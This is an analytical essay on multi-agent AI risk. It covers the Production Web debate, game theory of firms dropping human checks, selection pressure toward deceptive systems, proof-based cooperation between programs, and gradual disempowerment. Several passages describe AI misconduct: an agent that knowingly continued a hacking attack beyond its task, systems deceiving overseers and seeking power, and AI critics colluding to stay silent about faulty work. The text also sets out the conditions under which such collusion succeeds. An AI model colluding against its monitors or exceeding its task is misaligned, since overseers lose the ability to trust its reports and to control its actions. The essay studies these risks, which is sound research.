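Another commenter suspected that the two men were imagining different meetings. A system that a small team can correct in a couple of days is only slightly misaligned, but something is badly wrong with one that takes a large part of its original training effort to correct. This seems right. Instead of arguing about a word, people could measure how fast a system drifts when nobody corrects it and how much effort it takes to correct.

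It also matters whom the system serves. A different commenter pointed out that companies usually try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. A shareholder may breathe the company's pollution, be a locked-in customer, or own shares in a rival that the company ruins. A system perfectly aligned with the share price could therefore harm the shareholders, so Christiano's puzzle arises only if the system serves them as people.

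### Two boards and their checks

With small changes, the earlier testing game shows how obedient systems can leave both their owners worse off. Two firms now decide whether to keep human checks on their AI systems. As before, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops checks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does better by dropping checks, whatever the other firm does, so each board's system correctly advises it to drop them. Both boards follow the advice and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would have got if both had kept the checks, even though neither system lied or disobeyed.

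The boards could sign a contract that requires both to keep their checks but takes effect only if both sign. A board that signs gets 3 if the other signs too, and 2 if the other refuses, the same as without a contract. Signing can't leave a board worse off, so both have reason to sign. Like the fine for untested releases, the contract still needs somebody to enforce it, because a board that signs and secretly drops its checks gets 4.

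Better alignment could also help, as the same example shows. Suppose a firm without checks takes 2 units of business from a firm that keeps them, but loses *d* units because its unwatched system drifts from what the board wants. Setting *d* = 1 gives the payoffs above. If both firms drop their checks, neither takes business from the other, and each gets 3 − *d*.

| Loss from drift (*d*) | What both boards do without a contract | What each gets |
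|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep checks | 3 |
| 1.5 | Drop checks | 1.5 |
| 1 | Drop checks | 2 |
| 0 | Drop checks | 3 |

The bottom row is Christiano's case, in which systems don't drift, so the boards lose nothing by leaving them unchecked and don't need a contract. But cutting the loss only from 3 to 1.5 leaves both boards worse off, because they are then tempted to drop their checks while drift still harms them.

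This is close to what Critch feared. Christiano had objected that the story conflicted with Critch's earlier view that companies decide when to deploy a system almost entirely by its reliability, since the companies in the story accept less reliable systems to get more capable ones. Critch replied that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage. Such a system can be much less reliable than everyone needs if all the companies deploy at once.

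Shah reviewed the story for his newsletter on alignment research and thought it would stop being plausible if either alignment or coordination were much better. He guessed that, other things equal, an additional technical researcher would still do more good by working on *intent alignment*, getting a system to try to do what its operator wants. But he thought this difference mattered less than which topic the researcher found more interesting.

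Critch agreed enthusiastically with that last point. He wanted newcomers to work on bargaining because he still expected companies to pay for alignment themselves, but he wasn't asking alignment researchers to quit. He said he would change his advice if the largest companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano answered that the companies in the story are trying to do this and failing.

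Based on the table, Shah's ranking is right if research can bring the drift close to zero, but the contract is worth more if research is likely to stall halfway.

### Could the systems negotiate a way out?

Kosoy accepted that systems serving different users might interact badly and that better design might prevent this, but she doubted that people would have to work out the design themselves. If single/single alignment is solved, people can ask their aligned systems to design cooperative ones. Even systems not built to cooperate would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw some chance of their rivals doing the same. The firms in the two-firm contract have the same kind of reason, since they lose nothing by offering to sign.

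Another commenter asked why one of the story's automated chief executives doesn't explain the danger to its board, propose a deal and take it to the other companies, whose systems have probably reached the same conclusion.

The plan depends on aligned systems arriving early enough. Kosoy noted that they might have to compete with unaligned systems already in use, in which case making them safe mustn't make them less capable. She suspected that at least some loss of capability was unavoidable, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start.

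Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in before competition between companies killed anyone. He pointed out that in 2021 the United States and its main allies produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force companies to slow down, and they are strong enough to sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders. Shulman expected those leaders to treat the threat like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than like climate change. He acknowledged that this could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

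Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, compared with about 3 percent at most through a takeover by a single system. In his scenario, the danger grows too gradually to prompt an emergency meeting. Part of one country's business world starts to value efficiency over everything else and makes the country more productive. By the time this worries a rival country, the first country's leaders can no longer control the new business culture, and the rival copies it.

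Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest. Critch answered with Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. Many firms could share the simple goal of production, but human values are complicated and hard to agree on.

Christiano tested this idea on American and Chinese widget makers. For it to work, the two industries would have to cooperate better with each other than their countries do, perhaps by freely sharing what they know. But an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would earn less than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate firms that shared. Critch replied that two monopolies might well charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but it is ordinary trade. He planned to write a separate post on the confusion.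 This was the weakest part of his case, because he had no clear example of firms cooperating for the sake of production itself.

Another commenter gave a better example by rewriting Critch's flash war so that everyone in it means well. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but not very good at strategy. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation and sincerely persuade the leaders that this is safe. Then something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop.

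Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that were bad at forecasting. The commenter answered that leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and assume it was good at forecasting too, especially if they were in a hurry. In this story the systems have the right aims but lack competence, so more work on their aims wouldn't prevent the war, but testing them on bargaining and crises might.

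### How close to perfect is close enough?

Part of the disagreement came from treating "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. Critch thought this was unsafe because small chances of failure accumulate, as in his earlier calculation about a million delegations. Rounding 0.9999 up to 1 hides this, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) rather than 1.

The multiplication again assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a million copies of one model would all share any fatal flaw, and that the chance of such a flaw is 0.01 percent. There is then a 99.99 percent chance that no copy fails and a 0.01 percent chance that every copy does. The average number of failures is 100 whether or not failures are independent, but independent copies would almost certainly produce some scattered failures, while a shared flaw could make every copy fail. People worried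 about extinction may well prefer the scattered failures.

Großmann argues that rare failures can add up to a large risk, because autonomous systems may copy a failure to many others and competition may reward it. A single failure need not be a disaster, and a hundred bad contracts in a million would be an excellent record for most companies, but the overall risk depends heavily on whether failures spread or get repaired.

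Suppose each generation of AI systems designs the next and adds an alignment error of 0.0001. Without repair, the errors add up to 1 after 10,000 generations. If each generation also removes half the error it inherits, the total never rises above 0.0002. Critch considered the possibility of such repair, which he called a "basin of convergence" around perfect alignment. He doubted that the basin was wide or that anyone could define it without considering what other people were demanding in their own negotiations. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the story was dangerous exactly to the degree that its systems were misaligned.

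### What does it cost to keep human values?

Even a perfectly aligned system spends some resources on what its owner wants, and a rival that wants only to grow doesn't. Over a long enough time this could matter. Suppose capital grows by 20 percent a year, compounding continuously, and an owner diverts a share *s* of the growth to human ends while a rival reinvests everything. After *t* years, the owner's size as a fraction of the rival's is

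e^(−0.2*st*).

| Share of growth diverted | Size relative to the rival after 100 years | Years until the owner is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 347 |
| 5% | 37% | 69 |
| 20% | 2% | 17 |

Much of the disagreement is about which row of this table is realistic. Christiano thought the necessary share was very low. In his example, most people save 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only about 31 percent, which strengthens his argument. He added that taxes already transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers, and that seizures in war could easily outweigh the effect.

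Faster growth alone would make the owner fall behind sooner, but not further. The rival in the table grows about 485 million times larger in a century. If AI compressed the same growth into ten years, the owner would end up just as far behind.

The outcome depends heavily, however, on whether human needs take a fixed share of growth or a fixed amount. Food, water and air for a given population cost roughly a fixed amount. If they take 20 percent of the owner's growth at the start, and the amount stays the same while the owner's capital grows, then after a century the owner is about 80 percent of the rival's size. If they always took 20 percent of growth, it would be 2 percent. Nearly all of the loss in the fixed-amount case comes in the first ten years, when the owner falls to 83 percent.

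This fits both men's views. Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the first years of a competition between powerful systems, when it would take a much larger share of what anyone has. He also expected coordination itself to take a lot of resources. Christiano thought most of the extra burden would come from unfinished alignment research.

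Shulman had made the long-run argument earlier. He imagined two civilisations spreading through an empty universe. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can copy the second until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, then turn to creating happy lives. Its probes must carry some extra instructions, which he guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. By the time the fast civilisation has travelled 10 billion light years, the other is a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so the gap can't keep growing forever.

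The economist Robin Hanson replied that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter added that the goals must not change on the way and that each civilisation must be able to defend what it has settled. Shulman thought the risk of goals changing was manageable, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than living cells can.

People on Earth have to keep breathing during the competition, so growing first and spending later works for only part of what they want. But survival probably takes relatively few resources. The early years remain dangerous mainly because a rival with a temporary lead might attack instead of waiting to outgrow everyone. Christiano named war and insecure property as the most obvious ways such competition could do harm. He thought people should therefore be discussing treaties to prevent them, which meant that he and Critch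 were both talking about bargaining.

### Would selection remove the systems that serve people?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition would gradually change the systems themselves. AI meets the conditions for natural selection, he argues, because systems vary, new ones keep many features of the old, and some spread more widely than others. Companies copy the designs that do well, and a generation of software can last minutes instead of decades. He therefore expects selection to shape AI even though people design it.

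Hendrycks argues that competition among AI systems favours selfish traits. Some companies will tell their systems never to break the law, and others will tell them not to get caught. The second kind of system has more options. It may rarely break the law, but it does better when breaking the law gives it an advantage. Meanwhile, people stop checking systems that have made no mistakes for months, and give them vaguer tasks along with control of bank accounts and staff. Eventually, the most successful systems deceive people and seek power. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

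"Selfish" here describes a system's effects, so a system can be selfish without having a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts a system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand, because people then have less control.

A system that breaks the law for a company that wants it to is serving its user well, and the harm falls on everyone else. Single/single alignment does not prevent this. But a system that deceives its own company has stopped serving its user, and companies don't want to buy such systems. Selection can favour deceptive systems only if buyers can't tell them apart from honest ones, so better methods of detecting deception would greatly weaken the argument that it will.

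Small advantages add up over many generations. Suppose 1 percent of systems are willing to break the law, and they spread 1 percent faster than the others in each round of copying. They make up half of all systems after about 460 rounds. But if fines and lost customers make them spread 1 percent slower, they dwindle to about 0.01 percent in the same number of rounds. The argument therefore depends on the environment, which people can partly control. Hendrycks accepts this, and proposes more careful design of systems' motives, limits on what systems may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

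Shulman's reasoning also implies that a system that cares about people can compete as hard as one that doesn't, as long as acting on that care takes few resources or can be delayed. Error correction removes most accidental changes to a system, but not deliberate ones. If a company weakens its system's constraints to make more money, every copy will have the weaker constraints.

### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

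Großmann generalized Critch's worry in 2026, claiming that alignment "does not compose". A group of aligned systems isn't necessarily aligned. An aligned group may also do harm once it deals with institutions and other groups, so people have to establish alignment again at every level.

The claim is logically correct, and the case of the two boards proves it, because each system served its owner and both owners lost. The same thing happens to people with loyal lawyers, so the problem isn't special to AI. We can't determine by logic alone how bad the harm would be, or whether aligned systems would notice it and arrange a contract.

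Experiments haven't settled this either. Großmann cites several in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members, but concedes that none shows the members were perfectly aligned to begin with. The same is true of a real case he mentions, a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned that it should continue, partly because its peers were doing it. The group may have made things worse, but an agent that knowingly exceeds its task wasn't aligned in the first place.

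A fair test also needs a definition of alignment fixed in advance. Großmann warns that if every harmful result counts as evidence of misalignment, the word just means that something went wrong. Critch raised the same problem in 2021 when he asked Kosoy whether she judged his companies' systems misaligned because of particular decisions or because everybody died. The second reading makes it true by definition that aligned systems never cause a catastrophe. Christiano's challenge to name the decision works better, because people can judge a decision by what the system and its owner knew at the time.

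In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) assume that every system is aligned with its user's intentions and values, then look for ways institutions could still break down. A related essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that most questions about safety have no answer until somebody specifies where a model is used.

Their clearest example is a government agency that must consider public comments on a new rule. Writing a comment used to take effort, which limited how many arrived. Suppose 100 groups each send 10 comments, and the agency's staff can read all 1,000. Then AI makes comments almost effortless to write, and each group sends 1,000. The staff can now read only one in a hundred. Each group still gets about 10 comments read, so the groups have gained nothing, but a citizen who writes a single comment by hand now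 has a 1 percent chance of being read. If one group went back to sending 10, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that the staff read any of them.

Every system in this example does what its user asks, and no single comment is false or offensive. It is harder to assume that the systems also share their users' *values*, because a user who values fair government might not want a thousand comments sent, and a system that understood this might say so. But the user would then have to choose between flooding the agency and being ignored, just as each board had to choose between dropping its checks and losing business. Good values would make people want an agreement to avoid such choices, but they would still have to reach one.

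The harm is real but looks repairable, so it is weak evidence for a catastrophe. Something like it has already happened with little help from AI. After the 2020 election in the United States, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County had to move staff away from running elections. An agency could verify who is writing and accept at most 10 comments from each group, so that its staff could read everything again. It could also let its own AI sort the comments, but any bias in the sorting would affect who gets heard. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that overwhelmed agencies will choose cruder barriers, such as fees and complicated forms, which shut out the people with the least time and money.

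Their example also bears on the dispute over the Production Web. The contract between the two boards works only if a court or regulator can detect and punish a breach, and Shulman's optimism depends on governments being able to act quickly. But courts and regulators also receive filings, and a company could have its perfectly obedient AI system write them to delay a case.

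## What can AI systems agree with one another, and do people gain from it?

AI systems can be more open than human negotiators, because nobody can look inside a person to check whether they mean what they promise. Others can inspect an AI system's code. A company that expects its rival to break a contract and overwhelm the court with filings might not need the court if it could read the software that makes the rival's decisions. If both sides run copies of the same model, each side already has a lot of information about the other. An owner can also bind a system in advance by giving it a fixed rule and then giving up the power to change it.

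*Open-source game theory* studies agents that read each other's code before they act. Such agents can keep agreements that people in the same position could not, including agreements that harm people.

### Reading the other side's code

The two boards in the earlier game each got 3 if both kept human checks on their AI systems and 2 if both dropped them. If only one board dropped its checks, it got 4 and the other got 1. Suppose each board now hands the decision to a program, and each program reads the other's code before deciding. Tennenholtz's program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither board would gain by replacing only its own.

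The simplest cooperative program keeps the checks if the other program's code is identical to its own, and drops them otherwise. If both boards submit it, both get 3. A board that submits anything else gets at most 2, because the other program then drops its checks. The boards can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, without a court to enforce an agreement or a reputation to protect.

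But these programs cooperate only if their code matches exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation, even though the comment has no effect on the program. So would writing one copy in Python and the other in C++. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable partners would help a little, but somebody would have to judge every program on it beforehand.

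### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could make this judgement itself. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. For the boards, cooperating means keeping the checks and defecting means dropping them. As long as FairBot's rules of proof are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program will cooperate too.

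Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is much harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a rule for going first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in logic. Suppose a proof system can prove, for some statement P, that if P has a proof, then P is true. Under the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, both FairBots will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P.

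This seems to produce cooperation from nothing, but the argument behind it is fairly short:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "If S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combined with S itself, this proves that both FairBots cooperate.
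3. The FairBots find this second proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both cooperate, which is exactly what S states.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore a proof of S. Since S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

The original FairBot could search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch's 2016 version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small, two FairBots defect against each other. But Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that guarantees they cooperate once *k* is large enough. The two programs can differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

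Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof first. This approach is less flexible, because a ready-made proof works only for programs close to the ones it describes.

Limited computation is a bigger problem for more sophisticated programs. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate if they have unlimited computation, but under a limit each has to prove that one of the other's searches will fail, and that proof may itself be too long to find.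 *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a PrudentBot with limited computation and shows that whether two copies of it cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so defection remains possible. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds spread. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation under their assumed answer to the unsolved problem, and about 96 percent did under the opposite answer. FairBot was present in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found.

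### Rules that turn out differently than they sound

Critch, Dennis and Russell compared FairBot with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs with enough time to search for proofs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more lenient than FairBot and never takes advantage of a program that cooperates. If there is a proof that both will defect, both find it and defect, so Löb's theorem now guarantees mutual defection.

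| Rule | Against a copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot:** defect unless there is proof that the other will cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| **CUPOD:** cooperate unless there is proof that the other will defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| **DIMCID:** defect if there is proof that "if I cooperate, the other defects" | Both defect | DIMCID defects |

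The bottom right cell differs from the answer given by Critch and colleagues, who set this case as an easy exercise and said that both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that answer wrong by showing that DIMCID defects against everyone. DIMCID defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other defects". That statement is automatically true if DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID will defect is enough to make it defect, whatever the other program does. DIMCID's inventors meant the rule to guard against exploiters, but it leads the program to defect against even the most generous partner.

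Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. Critch and colleagues had guessed this answer but could not prove it. The new proof applies to one particular proof system, and a computer has checked it.

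Critch and colleagues think institutions could behave like these programs, since a company can let others read its bylaws. If two companies trust each other only because neither knows much about the other, transparency could end their cooperation by leading each to expect the other to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution adopt a FairBot-like policy before it becomes transparent. Two such institutions could inspect each other and sign a "cooperative affidavit", a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The affidavit would need no enforcement, because each institution's own policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will.

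The theorems are only suggestive for people, because they assume that the code each side reads is the code that runs. A board can quietly change its policy after an inspection, and a company could show inspectors one program and run another.

### Who commits first?

The two boards at least want the same agreement. Parties often want different ones, as in an example that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, use. Two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil, and if both insist on having it, they may go to war. These payoffs, from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, fit a standoff of that kind:

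| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If country A binds itself to insist and B finds out in time, B does best to yield, because yielding gives B 1 and war gives it −9. A then gets 5. But B could do the same to A, so each country gains by binding itself first. If both bind themselves before either finds out about the other, they go to war.

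Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about commitment races especially for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone else maliciously caused its bad options, so it gives in to whoever commits first, which gives others a reason to commit first.

Both sides can act sensibly and still cause the disaster. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B has already bound itself in secret, and that B will otherwise yield. If A binds itself now, it expects 5(1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 5 − 14*p*. If it waits and yields, it expects 3 − 2*p*. Binding is better whenever *p* is below one in six. If both countries put the chance at 10 percent, both bind themselves and get −9.

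Transparency can make this worse. If others can see that a program cannot back down, its threat of war is much more convincing than a president's, which may be a bluff. This gives the program's owner more reason to deploy it.

Perhaps very capable systems would avoid commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a system could avoid being pressured by making its own commitment before modelling the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating.

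### The same contest with lower stakes

The countries could toss a coin for the desert, which gives each an average of 3. But a country that is confident its rival will back down expects 5, so it refuses, and even one that isn't confident has reason to pretend it is. They need an agreement that doesn't depend on what would have happened without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the game that leaves every party at least as well off however the original game would have gone. In their version, people delegate a game to representatives and jointly change the instructions they give them.

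Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example that adds one option to the standoff. B can give up its claim completely, leaving A with 8 and B with nothing. B would never choose this on its own, because it always gets more by yielding in the ordinary way. But the total of 8 is more than the 6 that the countries share when at least one yields, so A could compensate B and have something left over.

The countries sign a binding agreement. Each secretly writes "insist" or "yield" on paper, they reveal the papers at the same time, and the agreement determines what they do next.

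| What they write | Old payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery, with 5 chances in 12 of war and 7 in 12 that both yield |
| A insists, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B gives up its claim and A pays it 3 |
| A yields, B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B gives up its claim and A pays it 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B gives up its claim and A pays it 4 |

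Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives haven't changed. A country that would have insisted in the old game has just as much reason to write "insist" in the new one. So neither country is worse off, whatever the two would have done in the old game, and they don't need to agree on what that would have been.

The incentives are the same, so the countries still race to commit first. The agreement makes a clash less damaging but doesn't prevent it. It also has to be binding, and the countries need some way to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on randomly generated games and found that payments, in particular, made safe improvements available much more often.

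Programs might achieve part of this without agreeing on a specific improvement beforehand. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that renegotiate when their original choices would lead to a wasteful result. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program. Each can then count on at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning an outcome for which no alternative is better for everyone. In the original standoff, that payoff is 1 instead of −9. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

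### Agreements that leave people out

These payoffs leave out the people who live in the desert. A Pareto improvement benefits the players, but everyone else may lose. If AI systems bargain faithfully for two countries, the citizens of those countries can gain, but the same methods also help systems with their own goals pursue them.

Suppose two AI critics review a factory design, and each can either report the other's faulty work or stay silent. Their developer rewards reporting, so the critics face the same payoffs as the two boards, with silence taking the place of keeping checks. Whatever the other does, each critic does better by reporting, so the developer expects both to report. But if both critics follow FairBot's rule and can read each other's code, both stay silent. The critics' successful cooperation is collusion from the point of view of the people who rely on them.

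Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can make collusion difficult by using many diverse systems that know little about one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adds restrictions on communication and argues that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to meet most of these conditions. Competing proposals improve quality, for instance, and varied critics catch more errors. A fixed model that keeps no memory between problems gives stable results, and it also can't cooperate with another system in return for earlier help. Drexler concludes that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they can't trust any single member.

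Adding more AI critics helps only if they really differ. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20 percent chance of exposing a dishonest design. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them exposes it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If the critics are copies that always make the same decision, the probability is 80 percent.

Yudkowsky rejected Drexler's argument in an online discussion. He thought it rash to assume that people could prevent twenty systems much smarter than they are from cooperating with one another if all the systems would do better that way. Each system could model a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if enough of those minds would cooperate in return. People couldn't join this arrangement, because they can't model the systems well enough to know which of them would keep a bargain. If people could, he added, they could make a deal with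 a single system and wouldn't need twenty to watch each other.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general claims about smart entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to protect the world before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that systems with bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering and at testing defences, and could use that time to make the world much harder to attack.

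Another suggestion was to give the systems opposing goals. If two systems' goals were exact opposites, anything that helped one would hurt the other, so they could have nothing to agree on. Yudkowsky granted that at least one of them might then have a reason to defect, but he thought giving systems opposite goals required far more control over their goals than current training gives.

Two FairBots cooperate even though they share no goals, exchange no messages, meet only once and may have quite different code. Several of Drexler's conditions would therefore not stop them, which supports Yudkowsky on one important point. Having too little information about each other would stop them, so the dispute depends heavily on how much capable systems could find out or guess.

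### How much do the systems need to know?

Duclaux and colleagues studied this with programs that get only partial information about each other. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each program also has a level of caution, which is how likely it must be, before the program cooperates, that the other is one it would cooperate with.

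Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. Programs that required 80 percent confidence always ended up defecting at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. For programs that required 50 percent confidence, the threshold was 0.14 when the information came from the programs' behaviour and 0.07 when it came from their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

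These are eight simple programs playing one game, so the numbers don't carry over to real AI systems. If the pattern does carry over, a developer who hides half of what the critics could learn about one another might prevent all collusion or none of it, depending on how cautious the critics are.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general result. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, then reading code makes no difference, and the only stable outcomes in which each side picks a single program are those of the ordinary game. For the critics, this means both report. A developer could aim for this by keeping any critic from knowing which of the others would report it, for example with a confidential channel for complaints.

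The same secrecy would also prevent agreements that people want, such as the boards' agreement to keep human checks. People also need to understand AI systems to oversee them. Duclaux and colleagues expect tools for interpreting a model's internal workings to help identify what allows other agents to predict it. If the systems can use those tools too, research that helps people oversee AI may also help the systems make deals with one another.

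### From programs to language models

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to use them to prove much about what it will do. Researchers have tried two ways around this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write short programs that play for them, so the opponent can read the program even though it can't read the model. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, which read another agent's code and respond to it without a formal proof.

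Without proof, an agent also loses FairBot's protection, because a model that misjudges another agent's code may cooperate with one that defects. Agents can still cooperate under some uncertainty about what the other will do. Critch and colleagues analysed programs that cooperate with probability *q* if they can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. If their proof searches are large enough and *q* is at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 percent when *q* is 95 percent. But these programs still have to prove something about each other, and no comparable guarantee exists for two language models that only judge each other likely to cooperate.

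Language models may need less evidence than FairBot. A model that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself can predict much of the copy's behavior by considering what it would do in the same position. A company that uses copies of one model as both designers and critics therefore gives them some of the knowledge they need to collude, even if it never lets them communicate.

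## What happens to economies, cultures and states that no longer need people?

People could lose control of their future without any AI systems colluding against them. In gradual disempowerment, the threat model that Kulveit and colleagues set out in January 2025, companies, voters and governments hand work to AI for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until the institutions that run society can manage without people. The argument has six steps:

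1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. Both of these influences weaken as AI replaces people, so the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
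5. Drift in one system makes the others drift.
6. If enough systems drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version they presented in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's most unusual claim is that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them.

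### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate steering *explicit alignment*, and use *implicit alignment* for the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. They think implicit alignment matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

| | How people steer it on purpose | Why it needs people | Whom AI could replace |
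|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Boycotts, strikes, choice of purchases and jobs | People do the work and buy the products | Workers, managers, investors |
| **Culture** | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas spread through human minds | Writers, teachers, companions, part of the audience |
| **State** | Votes, public consultations, protest | People pay taxes, fight and run offices | Taxpayers, soldiers, police, officials |

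In the United States, about 60 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. (The figures overlap because the first is a share of income and the second is a share of spending.) A café sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, wages stop linking what the economy produces to what people want.

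Culture needs people to carry it, so a harmful ideology can spread, but one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could keep such an ideology going. They cite a small, harmless precedent in "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text were then enough to make another company's model behave like it.

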